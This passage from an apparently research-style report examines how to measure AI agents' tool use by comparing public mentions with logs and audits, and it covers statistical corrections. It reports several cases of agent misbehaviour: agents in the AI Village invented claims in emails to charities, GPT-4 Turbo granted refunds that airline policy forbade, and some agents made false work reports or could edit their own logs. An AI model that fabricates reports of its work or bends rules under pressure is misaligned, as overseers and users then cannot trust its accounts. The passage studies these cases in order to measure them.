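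Automated reinstalls can account for most of a package's downloads. Amplifying's *npm downloads*, a page that tracks coding agents, shows that daily downloads of OpenAI's Codex rose from about 1 million to between 13 and 46 million for one week from 30 April 2026, then returned to normal. The busiest week had 130.5 million downloads, about as many as 22 ordinary weeks combined. Based on the shape of the burst, Amplifying attributes it to automated systems around a new release.

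Download counts can also fall when use does not. Weekly npm downloads of Claude Code dropped from about 13 million to 8 million in late April 2026, when Anthropic began to recommend other ways of installing it. A researcher checking mentions of the two products against npm that spring would have seen a huge surge in downloads of one and a slump in the other, and neither change was a reliable sign of how many people used the product.

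### Usage figures from model providers

The companies that run models can observe tool calls, or at least the requests that lead to them. Several have published usage studies. Stein compares their results by the share of activity that belongs to computer and mathematical occupations:

| Record | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Copilot chatbot, conversations | January to September 2024 | 6.5% |
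| Perplexity's Comet browser agent, queries | July to October 2025 | 30.4% |
| Anthropic's Claude.ai, conversations | November 2025 | 36.0% |
| OpenAI's ChatGPT, usage | May 2024 to June 2025 | 36.6% |
| Anthropic's API, usage | November 2025 | 51.7% |
| OpenRouter, tokens | May to November 2025 | 58.0% |
| Published MCP tools | November 2024 to February 2026 | 65.8% |
| Downloads of MCP tools | November 2024 to February 2026 | 92.0% |

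These figures range from 6.5% to 92%, but they could all be correct because they come from different methods and products. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, measures tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. A long programming session uses far more tokens than a quick question, so programming has a larger share of tokens than of tasks. Microsoft's method spreads general activities over many occupations, which lowers each occupation's share. The products also attract different users. Only the figures for Comet, Anthropic's API and OpenRouter cover agents that can take actions, while the three chatbots could at most search or analyze data.

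Few provider studies report on tool calls. On OpenRouter, requests with tool calls grew to roughly 15% of all tokens by late 2025. In July 2026, Microsoft researchers published an analysis of 13.5 million conversations with GitHub Copilot, its coding assistant. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) says the Microsoft researchers reported only totals and averages and did not release the logs, so outsiders can't check how they counted.

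A provider also sees only the work that goes through its own service. If an OpenClaw agent uses one company's model for email and another's for its calendar, each company sees only one of the two tasks. Claude.ai and ChatGPT are not available in China, so agents there are missing from both services' data.

### Traces in public repositories

Coding agents leave some of the most complete public traces. GitHub runs agents on its own computers for developers who assign them a task. If the project is public, the log of everything the agent did is public too. AgentLogs, a dataset Richards and colleagues collected from 40,565 projects with at least ten stars, covers 635,886 sessions between May 2025 and September 2026, with 28.5 million tool calls. It includes sessions that failed, which is a major advantage over SWE-chat, the collection behind several of the studies of false work reports. SWE-chat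 contains only sessions from developers who installed a logging program and saved its records with their code, so successful work is probably overrepresented.

Reading and editing files made up 39.9% of the calls in AgentLogs, running commands made up 37.4%, and GitHub operations such as commenting made up 3.8%. Sessions with logs averaged 45.6 calls. For any of these sessions, a researcher can look up which tools the agent called, what input it gave them, and what they returned.

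Counts from such detailed logs can still mislead. Between 24 November and 8 December 2025, GitHub recorded 54,299 sessions, or about 3,600 a day. But 35,080 of them were requests for code review, which rarely appear as sessions at other times. Richards and colleagues think GitHub briefly recorded these requests differently. Without the review requests, the rate was about 1,300 a day.

The number of sessions later peaked at about 3,000 a day in April 2026 and fell to about 840 by September. Developers may have lost interest in GitHub's Copilot agent, or moved to agents on their own computers, which AgentLogs doesn't cover. Copilot also accounted for 98.8% of the recorded runs, and only 2.18% of the projects the researchers searched had any sessions.

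A count of calls by tool can hide what the agent was doing. In 180 runs of *APEX-Harm*, a safety test that takes place in shared workspaces, Gemini 3.8 made 8,700 direct calls to MCP servers. *APEX-Harm* (2026) reports that 87.6% of them went to a tool for running code, which the agent used for tasks such as searching files and inspecting spreadsheets. Only 0.1% went to the calendar, but any work the agent did through code was counted only as code execution. Counting the commands in AgentLogs raises the same problem, although researchers can read those commands.

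### The argument for reading logs

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, argue that nobody can interpret an agent's test score properly without examining what the agent did. An agent may pass by finding the answer online, pass while doing something harmful, or fail because a tool was missing, and the final score doesn't show any of this. Their paper covers benchmarks, not deployed agents, but their four principles would also suit a study of how agents use the calendar skill.

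Their first principle is to decide what the analysis should establish, because this determines which errors matter. Someone looking for agents that delete calendars should worry most about missing a case, since a person can easily check the few that turn up. Someone estimating the share of agents that use the skill has to worry equally about missed cases and false alarms. The next principle is to make sure the log contains the essential information. To tell whether an agent should have loaded the skill, a researcher needs the operator's request as well as the list of calls.

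People also need to check the labels. Kirgis and colleagues recommend reading sample logs, writing precise rules for identifying the behavior, and testing the labels against human judgments on logs that weren't used to write the rules. Finally, researchers should measure how the labels relate to outcomes, but not claim that one caused the other unless they have run an experiment.

Kirgis and colleagues applied these principles to the airline part of τ-Bench, in which an agent answers a simulated customer, looks up bookings and follows the airline's policy. Thirteen models had attempted its 50 tasks repeatedly. The researchers used language models to look for wrongly graded results, then checked every task by hand. They found faults in 25 tasks: nine in which the official answer contradicted the policy, eight with ambiguous instructions, and eight with errors in the database or the grading.

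The score, pass^5, is the share of tasks an agent would complete in all five attempts. Without the faulty tasks, the average rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, or from 10.4 of 50 tasks to 10 of 25. The agents had therefore reliably passed almost none of the faulty tasks, and nearly all of the improvement came from removing them.

The search began with tasks that almost every agent failed. This is a sensible way to find unfair tasks, but it may have missed tasks that agents passed without doing the work, so the corrected average could be too high.

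In 13 of the sound tasks, the customer pressed the agent to break the policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same pass^5, but the logs also showed that GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in, for instance by granting a refund it should have refused.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that people would still need to read logs even with better benchmarks, because designers can't foresee every shortcut. They also argue that the outcome isn't all that matters, because an agent that succeeded by an odd route may fail when conditions change slightly. A serious objection is that reading logs at scale requires language models as judges, which make mistakes. Kirgis and colleagues accept this, but argue that finding a particular behavior in a log is much easier than doing the task.

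### Do detectors and judges label traces correctly?

Recognizing a behavior is not always easy. Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026), in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, gave agents school arithmetic problems and a calculator that was sometimes wrong. Simple programs then labeled each trace, for example by whether the agent had checked the calculator's results. One of the researchers reviewed 81 traces for the same thing. The published agreement figures imply these counts:

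| | Reviewer found a check | Reviewer found none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program reported a check | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| Program reported none | 2 | 63 | 65 |
| Total | 6 | 75 | 81 |

The program and the reviewer agreed on 67 traces (83%), but only 4 of the 16 checks that the program reported were real, a positive predictive value of 25%. The program would have put the share of agents that check their results at 20%, while the reviewer found 7%. Because checks were rare, the two would have agreed on about 76% of traces by chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only 0.29.

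This happened because the program counted any repeated calculation as a check, even when the agent was stuck in a loop. A program that looked for repeated requests for free hours in a calendar could just as easily count a confused agent's requests as careful checking.

Two human annotators who had not seen any labels judged a random sample of 40 traces, and they agreed no better with each other about whether checking occurred (kappa 0.29). When people can't agree on whether a behavior occurred, we can't show that any automatic label for it is right.

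Agreement between language models is easier to get but may mean little. In *Canonical Procedural Actions*, Li, Li and Cheng (2026) had two runs of one Claude model label the actions in 32 customer-service traces, using 24 labels. Their labels overlapped by 0.982 out of a maximum of 1. When the two runs also had to cite the same surrounding events as evidence, the overlap dropped to 0.798. Replacing all 24 labels with a single one raised it to 0.986, although the labels then carried no information. Li and colleagues describe these figures as measures of repeatability because they had no human labels to compare with.

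Technical faults can also affect the count. In one of Adeniji and colleagues' experiments, a small model seemed to solve only 52% of a set of chemistry questions, but it solved 97% in the runs that the server handled correctly. In many other runs, the server returned the model's tool calls as ordinary text, so the tools never ran. A program that counted only properly formatted tool calls would have missed all of these attempts.

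### What the calls in a log leave out

An agent can call a tool and ignore the result, so a logged call doesn't show that the tool contributed to the answer. In one of the arithmetic traces, the calculator returned 5 for 2 × 3, and the agent carried on with 6 without comment. The log shows an ordinary tool call followed by a correct answer. Adeniji and colleagues estimate that, depending on the model, agents quietly replaced the wrong number in 10% to 85% of the cases where the researchers could tell what happened. When the agents looked up chemical data that they couldn't work out themselves, they used the wrong value the tool returned 97% of the time. Calls are therefore better evidence of reliance on a tool when it supplies new information than when it repeats what the model can already do.

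The program that carries out a call may also receive something different from what the log shows. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, studied 47,828 commands that coding agents had run on Windows computers at a company. Each command passes through several layers of software, any of which can drop a quotation mark or cut off a long text. Claude Code's command tool altered 12.0% of the commands that contained code, special characters or long text. Only a minority of the tool's commands did, so less than 5% of all its commands could have changed. But when the change affected backslashes, the wrong action ran without any error message in 80.7% of cases. Judges that read only the traces attributed 95.1% of the failures to the model, although the software layers had caused more than half.

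The agent itself can also change some records, so a log it can't edit is stronger evidence than one it can.

The biggest gap is in coverage. Traces contain emails, passwords and business plans, so operators have good reasons to keep them private. Researchers who do share traces may have to remove the most useful parts. According to Richards and colleagues, TraceLab, a collection of traces from 43 developers, leaves out all prompts, tool inputs and agent output, so a researcher could count the calls but couldn't tell whether an agent had booked a meeting or deleted one.

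OpenClaw agents are especially hard to observe because they run on their operators' own hardware. A model provider may see their requests, but if the model also runs locally, the only record may be on the operator's computer. Public logs come overwhelmingly from programming, whereas many agents on Moltbook have domestic jobs. Call rates from AgentLogs can't make up for the lack of logs from domestic agents, however many millions of calls they include.

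### Results in outside systems

The service where an agent acts keeps a record that doesn't depend on the agent's harness or the agent's own account of events. GitHub, for example, records whether a project accepted an agent's changes, and AgentLogs links its sessions to 317,878 pull requests. Acceptance is often a stricter standard than an automated test. Kirgis and colleagues cite a study in which software maintainers would have rejected half of the solutions that passed a well-known coding benchmark.

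Whether a developer accepts an agent's changes depends only partly on what the agent can do. The developer may have repaired the changes first, or rejected good work because the project no longer needed it. Acceptance or rejection also doesn't show which tools or skills the agent used, so it has to be read together with the session's log.

Calendar use is even harder to measure. A calendar company can count the events that programs create through its service, but it may not know whether a program was an agent, let alone which skill the agent had loaded. It also can't tell whether an event was set for the right time without the operator's original request, which is usually on the same private machine as the trace.

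## How could mention counts be checked and corrected?

The most direct way to check a count of mentions is to compare agents' posts with logs from the same agents. Researchers have often compared people's reports with logs, and the reports matched poorly. Economists have counted mentions of technologies in business documents to track how the technologies spread. This seems to have worked fairly well, partly because the test was easier.

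### What people report and what their devices record

*A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies* (Parry, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) combined studies that asked people how much they used digital media, mostly phones, and also logged their use. In 66 comparisons with a total of 52,007 participants, the average correlation between reports and logs was 0.38. Self-reports therefore accounted for only about 14% of the variation in logged use (0.38² ≈ 0.14).

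In a separate analysis of 49 comparisons, the average reported amount was within 5% of the logged average in only three. It was too high in 23 and too low in 23, so no standard discount would fix the errors.

Even a high correlation doesn't guarantee accurate amounts. In one study of 45 people, the correlation was 0.87, but participants reported an average of 73 minutes and the logs showed 4. The reports put people in roughly the right order but overstated their use by a factor of about 18. Mention counts could likewise rank tools correctly but give a badly wrong figure for uptake.

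Logs contain errors too. For example, a phone may record an app running in the background as active use. Parry and colleagues acknowledge that disagreement alone doesn't show which measure is wrong, but they consider logs more reliable. They cite several studies in which the accuracy of people's reports varied with how much media they used. If the same is true of agents, a correction that works for agents that use a tool heavily may be wrong for those that use it lightly.

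### What a mention in a job posting means

Kalyani, Bloom and colleagues (2024), in *The Diffusion of New Technologies*, used text to track the spread of 1,286 technologies across the United States. They collected two-word phrases that appeared in influential patents but not in ordinary English before 1970, then used Wikipedia to remove phrases that didn't describe technologies, such as "performance metrics". They found 51 million job postings from 2010 to 2019 that mentioned at least one of the technologies.

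To learn what these mentions meant, the researchers had people read 1,000 of the postings. In 80%, the mention concerned a task the employee would do, and in most of the others it described the company. Since companies tend to describe themselves at the start or end of a posting, the researchers ignored the first and last 50 words. This raised the share of mentions about the job to 91%.

They also searched transcripts of 321,373 earnings calls, in which executives discuss their results with investors. Technologies mentioned more often in the calls were generally mentioned more often in job postings too, and a line fitted to the two counts explained 57% of the variation. This agreement is some evidence that mentions track use, though a fashionable technology could attract mentions in both places before many firms used it.

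Employers have good reason to be accurate, because a company that asks for machine-learning skills it doesn't need will attract the wrong applicants. The person who writes the posting can also look up what the job involves, whereas someone estimating a week of phone use has to remember hundreds of short interactions. Kalyani and colleagues mainly wanted to know where and in which jobs mentions were more common, which is easier to answer than how much anyone used a technology.

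Their audit was also less demanding than a comparison with logs, because the researchers checked what the postings meant but not whether the firms used the technologies, or how many firms used one without mentioning it. Finer distinctions were harder. When the researchers used keywords to separate jobs that develop or produce a technology from jobs that only use it, they correctly classified 63% of the first group and 68% of the second.

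Researchers could do a similar audit of Moltbook by reading 1,000 mentions and removing the kinds of text that rarely describe an agent's own work, such as templates for creating cryptocurrency tokens. This would make the counts easier to interpret, but researchers would still need logs to check whether the remaining claims are true.

### Correcting a count for known errors

If a comparison with logs gives the sensitivity and specificity of mentions, a simple formula can correct the count. The epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 for medical screening tests. Some of the agents that mention a tool use it and others don't, so

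observed share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true share gives

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Among the 100 invented agents in the first section, 26% mentioned the calendar skill. Mentions had a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 90% for detecting use of the skill. The formula gives (0.26 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.50 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.16 / 0.40, or 40%, which matches the share that used the skill.

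The result can depend heavily on the specificity. Suppose that 28% of agents mention a tool and that sensitivity is 0.5:

| Specificity | Estimated share that uses the tool |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 45% |
| 0.80 | 27% |
| 0.75 | 12% |
| 0.72 | 0% |
| 0.70 | −10% |

Lowering specificity from 0.80 to 0.75 cuts the estimate by more than half. At 0.72, false mentions account for the whole count. A share can't be negative, so a negative estimate means that one of the error rates is wrong or that chance has distorted the observed share.

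The correction also magnifies sampling error. If the 28% comes from a random sample of 1,000 agents, its 95% margin of error is about 3 percentage points. With a specificity of 0.80, the formula divides that margin by 0.3, so the corrected share has a margin of about 9 points even if the error rates are exactly right.

In practice, the error rates would come from an audit and have their own margins of error. If 80 of 100 audited non-users don't mention the tool, the specificity is 0.80, plus or minus 0.08. This isn't precise enough to tell a true share of 27% from one of 12%. Reducing the margin to 0.02 would require auditing about 1,600 non-users.

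If sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, the denominator is zero and the formula has no answer. Users and non-users then mention the tool equally often, so mentions contain no information about use.

### Errors that differ between tools

Comparing tools is risky when agents talk about them differently. Tool A in this invented example might be a heavily promoted trading skill, and tool B a payroll program:

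| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that use it | 10% | 30% |
| Users that mention it | 90% | 20% |
| Non-users that mention it | 30% | 2% |
| All agents that mention it | 36% | 7.4% |

Tool B has three times as many users as tool A, but nearly five times as many agents mention tool A. The formula recovers the true shares if it uses each tool's own error rates. Using the average rates for both tools (a sensitivity of 0.55 and a specificity of 0.84) gives 51% for tool A and −22% for tool B, so applying the same correction to all tools can be worse than applying none.

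The number of false mentions probably differs a lot between tools on Moltbook. Nearly half of the links that Zerhoudi and colleagues extracted led to ClawHub, and many of these were probably spam. Only 290 links led to Wikipedia. If links were counted as mentions, a ClawHub skill could get thousands of false mentions, while a tool for searching Wikipedia would get very few.

### When a trend survives the errors

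Constant errors are less of a problem for trends. If sensitivity and specificity stay the same,

change in observed share = change in true share × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Mentions then move in the same direction as use, provided that users are more likely than non-users to mention the tool, but they understate the change. With a sensitivity of 0.5 and a specificity of 0.8, a doubling of use from 20% to 40% raises mentions only from 26% to 32%, an increase of less than a quarter. Growth rates and doubling times calculated from mentions are right only if there are no false mentions.

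A change in posting habits can make mentions fall while use rises. Suppose that in January 40% of agents use a new tool, and that 50% of users and 20% of non-users mention it. Then 32% of all agents mention it (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.2). By June, 60% of agents use the tool, but the novelty has worn off and only 30% of users mention it. If non-users mention it at the same rate as before, the share of agents mentioning it drops to 26% (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.2), although use has risen by half.

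Kalyani and colleagues describe a similar risk with job postings, where employers stop naming a technology once everyone has it. Few now specify that a job involves electricity, for example. The sociologist Robert Merton called this kind of disappearance "obliteration by incorporation". The researchers focused on fairly recent technologies to avoid it.

Error rates can also change when the mix of agents posting changes. Suppose that frequent posters mention 70% of the tools they use and occasional posters mention 20%. If the two groups are equally large, average sensitivity is 45%. If most occasional posters leave and frequent posters become 90% of the total, average sensitivity rises to 65%, though no agent has changed its habits. This could easily have happened on Moltbook. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia report that it had lost most of its active agents by October 2026, although those that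 remained were still writing roughly 10,000 posts a day.

Following the same agents over time removes the effect of newcomers and departures, but not of changes in how readily agents mention the tools they use. Researchers could partly check for such changes by counting mentions of something whose use can't have changed, such as the tool that agents use to publish their posts. If mentions of that tool and of the calendar skill both halved in the same week, the likely cause would be a change in what agents mention, not in what they use. The check would miss a change that affected mentions of only one tool, such as an increase caused by news about calendars, so researchers would still need to repeat their audit periodically.

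### The closest existing studies

A search in December 2026 found no study that links agents' public posts to those agents' logs, but several studies have compared other kinds of text with records of what agents did.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared logs with reports sent to developers in private messages. For a sample of 99 claims, a language model found support in the log for 67%, while a person who read the same logs found support for only 36%. The model accepted 37 claims that the person rejected and rejected only seven that the person accepted. An automatic comparison of posts with logs could similarly make agents look much more truthful than they are.

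*Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) compares agents' public descriptions of their proposed code changes with the changes themselves. But the finished code doesn't usually show which skill an agent loaded to write it.

In *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, Tekofsky checked messages from agents in the AI Village, where agents with their own computers pursue open-ended goals. Over two weeks, Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists, and most contained errors or made-up claims. For example, the charity Heifer International declined to use a tool for checking who qualifies for benefits. One agent still described the charity's reply as "social proof", and others repeated the idea. Agents later claimed in emails that Heifer had validated the tool and was deploying it globally.

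The check was informal and doesn't give an error rate for each kind of claim. But in a second round of emails, about a new puzzle game, most of the agents were fairly accurate at first and began to invent things after five or ten messages. This suggests that an audit should include agents' later posts as well as their first ones.

### Joining posts to logs

A validation study would need operators who agree to share their agents' logs. *SWE-chat* (2026) is a precedent. It has grown to almost 18,000 coding sessions, though its volunteers are early adopters.

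OpenClaw operators already have most of the necessary records. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of OpenClaw, found that a standard installation keeps nearly all of an agent's data in one hidden folder. The folder includes full conversations, tool calls, custom skills, memory notes and logs of scheduled tasks. It also contains login credentials and any photos or voice messages the operator has sent, so sharing the whole folder would be unsafe. A small program on the operator's machine could instead export only the names of skills and tools, when they were called and whether the calls succeeded.

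Some checks would require reading the operator's requests, and researchers should ask for separate permission to do so. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a scientific computing platform that always collects totals, such as the number of messages and the length of tool calls. It collects prompts and tool inputs only from users who have opted in. If the system can't read a user's setting, it assumes the user has not consented.

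The posts could come from a public collection such as *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026). The archive's creators considered ethics approval unnecessary for public posts by agents, but noted that operators may not have expected anyone to archive the posts. Joining the posts to private logs would be more intrusive and would probably need approval.

Operators would confirm which Moltbook account belongs to each agent, and researchers would match posts to log entries by date. If an agent writes on Friday that it has booked all of this week's meetings, researchers would check the calls logged since Monday. For a post that gives no time period, such as "I use the calendar skill", they would need to choose a rule in advance, perhaps requiring at least one use in the previous 30 days.

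People would sort each mention by the strongest claim it makes:

| Claim | Example | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Heard of it | "Has anyone tried the calendar skill?" | The post itself |
| Installed it | "My human gave me the calendar skill." | The skill was available to the agent on that date |
| Used it | "I used the calendar skill this morning." | The agent loaded the skill that morning |
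| Succeeded with it | "The calendar skill got all our meetings right." | The right events are in the calendar |

At least two people should classify each post independently, without seeing the logs. Knowing that an agent never loaded a skill could influence how they interpret an ambiguous sentence. Caban recommends measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa when the same two people label every item, and with Krippendorff's alpha when the number of people varies or some labels are missing. He suggests an alpha of at least 0.67 for exploratory work and 0.80 if the results will affect deployment or regulation.

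The hardest claim to confirm is that an agent succeeded. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) had a language model judge 2,160 simulated conversations between customers and airline or retail agents. The judge gave the same verdict a second time in 98.2% of cases, but agreed with a check of the final database in only 56.2%. In 11 conversations, the agent had made a change that company policy prohibited, and the judge passed at least ten of them. A simple rule caught all 11 by comparing whether the task called for a change with whether one had happened. For the calendar skill, researchers should therefore check the calendar itself before relying on a model's reading of the conversation.

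The logs need checking too. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) argues that an operator who claims to log every external action should compare the log with an independent record. For example, if an agent makes calendar bookings, every booking in the log should appear in the calendar's history, and every booking by the agent in that history should appear in the log. The comparison would still miss any action absent from both records.

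Researchers should also record how often each agent had a reason to use the skill. If an agent had no meetings to arrange, we can't tell whether it would have used the calendar skill. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about self-driving cars, where a crash count means little without the distance driven.

### Choosing which agents to audit

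The audit has to include agents that never mention the skill, because auditing only those that do would give the positive predictive value but not the sensitivity. Oversampling the smaller group is sensible as long as the analysis accounts for it.

For example, suppose researchers audit 100 agents that mention the calendar skill and 100 that don't, and find that 77 in the first group and 27 in the second use it. If 26% of all agents mention the skill, then agents that mention and use it are 0.26 × 0.77 = 20% of the population, and agents that use it without mentioning it are 0.74 × 0.27 = 20%. The sensitivity, or the share of agents using the skill that also mention it, is therefore 50%. The raw audit counts would give 77 of 104, or 74%, because agents that mention the skill are half of the sample but only 26% of the population.

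Since error rates differ between tools, the sample should cover several kinds: promoted marketplace skills, ordinary tools such as file search, confidential business tools, and programs covered in models' training data. Estimating sensitivity to within 10 percentage points requires up to about 96 agents that use each kind. For a skill that 5% of agents use, this would mean auditing nearly 2,000 randomly chosen agents, or using installation records to find users more efficiently.

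The most serious weakness of this design is its reliance on volunteers. A law firm is less likely to share logs than a hobbyist, and may also be less likely to let its agent discuss tools. Suppose 20% of operators take part and 40% of their agents use the skill. Without any assumption about the others, overall use could be anywhere from 8% to 88%. Researchers could compare what volunteers' agents and other agents post about and how often, then give more weight to the volunteers' agents that resemble the missing ones. This would help only with publicly visible differences.

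### A randomized test

A comparison of posts and logs can't show whether reading about a skill leads agents to adopt it, or whether having it improves their work. An experiment could. Researchers could write a harmless new skill, for example one that turns recipes into shopping lists, so that no agent had met it in training. They would show a post about the skill to a randomly chosen half of the participating agents and an unrelated post to the other half. Two weeks later, every agent would get the same recipe task. The results might look like this:

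| | Shown the skill | Shown an unrelated post |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 500 | 500 |
| Mentioned the skill | 60 | 5 |
| Installed it | 40 | 2 |
| Loaded it for the recipe task | 25 | 1 |
| Completed the task correctly | 300 | 290 |

In this invented case, seeing the post raised mentions by 11 percentage points and installations by about 8. Success was 2 points higher, but the margin of error is about 6 points, so there may have been no improvement. The comparison has to include all 500 agents in each group, because the 40 that installed the skill may differ from the rest in other ways.

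The experiment would also measure how well mentions identify adopters of a new skill. If 40 agents installed the skill, 60 mentioned it, and 15 did both, then only a quarter of the agents that mentioned it would be adopters, and relying on mentions would miss 25 of the 40 adopters.

Since so few agents would load the skill, a second experiment should install it directly on a random half of a new set of agents. This would better test whether the skill helps, while the first experiment would show whether posts spread it.

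*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* covers trials in which people get access to AI, but several of its warnings apply here. If a model changes halfway through, the two halves of the experiment test different agents, so researchers should keep the model and harness versions the same throughout. They should also check that each agent received the post. The guidelines recommend a significance threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims instead of the usual 0.05, which would require about 70% more agents for the same 80% chance of detecting an effect.

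Agents in the second group might also hear about the skill from agents in the first, as five apparently did in the table. This would make the post's effect look smaller than it was. Assigning all of an operator's agents, or all the agents in a submolt, to the same group would help. In the 12 days of data that Zerhoudi and colleagues used to count capability mentions, only 27.9% of agents were active in more than one submolt. But agents can read a submolt without posting there, so the researchers would need to record what each agent saw.

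Operators would have to agree to all this in advance, because attackers also commonly use posts to persuade agents to install software. The skill should work without internet access or special permissions.

### Using a small audit to correct a large sample

Even a successful study might obtain logs from only a few hundred agents, while posts are available from tens of thousands. Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method that Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines the two. A model first predicts from posts whether each agent uses the skill. Researchers then measure the model's average error on the audited agents and use it to correct the prediction for everyone:

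estimated share = average prediction for all agents + average of (truth − prediction) for audited agents

Suppose a model reads posts from 40,000 agents and predicts that 28% use the calendar skill. Among 400 randomly audited agents, it predicts 116 users. The logs show that 20 of these don't use the skill and that the model missed 12 agents that do, so the actual number is 108. The average error is (108 − 116) / 400, or −2 percentage points. Adding this to 28% gives a corrected estimate of 26%.

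The audit alone would have given 27%, with a 95% margin of error of 4.4 points. The combined estimate has a margin of 2.8 points, and an audit alone would have needed more than 900 agents to match it. Bias in the predictions, in either direction, does not bias the combined estimate, because the audit is used to measure and remove it.

The gain depends on how accurate the predictions are, and simple mentions may not be accurate enough. In the first section's example, half of the users and a tenth of the non-users mention the skill. At those rates, if every agent that mentions the skill is predicted to use it and every other agent is predicted not to, the combined estimate is no more precise than the audit alone. A later version of the method gives weak predictions less weight. With the best weight, about one half, adding the mentions improves precision as much as increasing the audit from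 400 agents to 500. A model that also considered how an agent wrote about the skill might do better, but only a comparison with logs could show that.

Unlike the Rogan–Gladen formula, the method doesn't assume that error rates from another study still apply. But it assumes that the audited agents are a random sample of those in the large dataset, or that researchers know how likely each agent was to be selected. An audit of volunteers breaks this assumption. If volunteers' agents are unusually open about their tools, the model will miss fewer tool users among them than among other agents, and the correction will be too small.

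Researchers should also test the model on agents they didn't use to train it, because its errors would otherwise look smaller than they are. Each tool and each period needs its own correction. A correction based on a February 2026 audit would not work for posts from October, when different agents were posting under different site instructions. If the large dataset contains only agents that post on Moltbook, the corrected share applies only to them.
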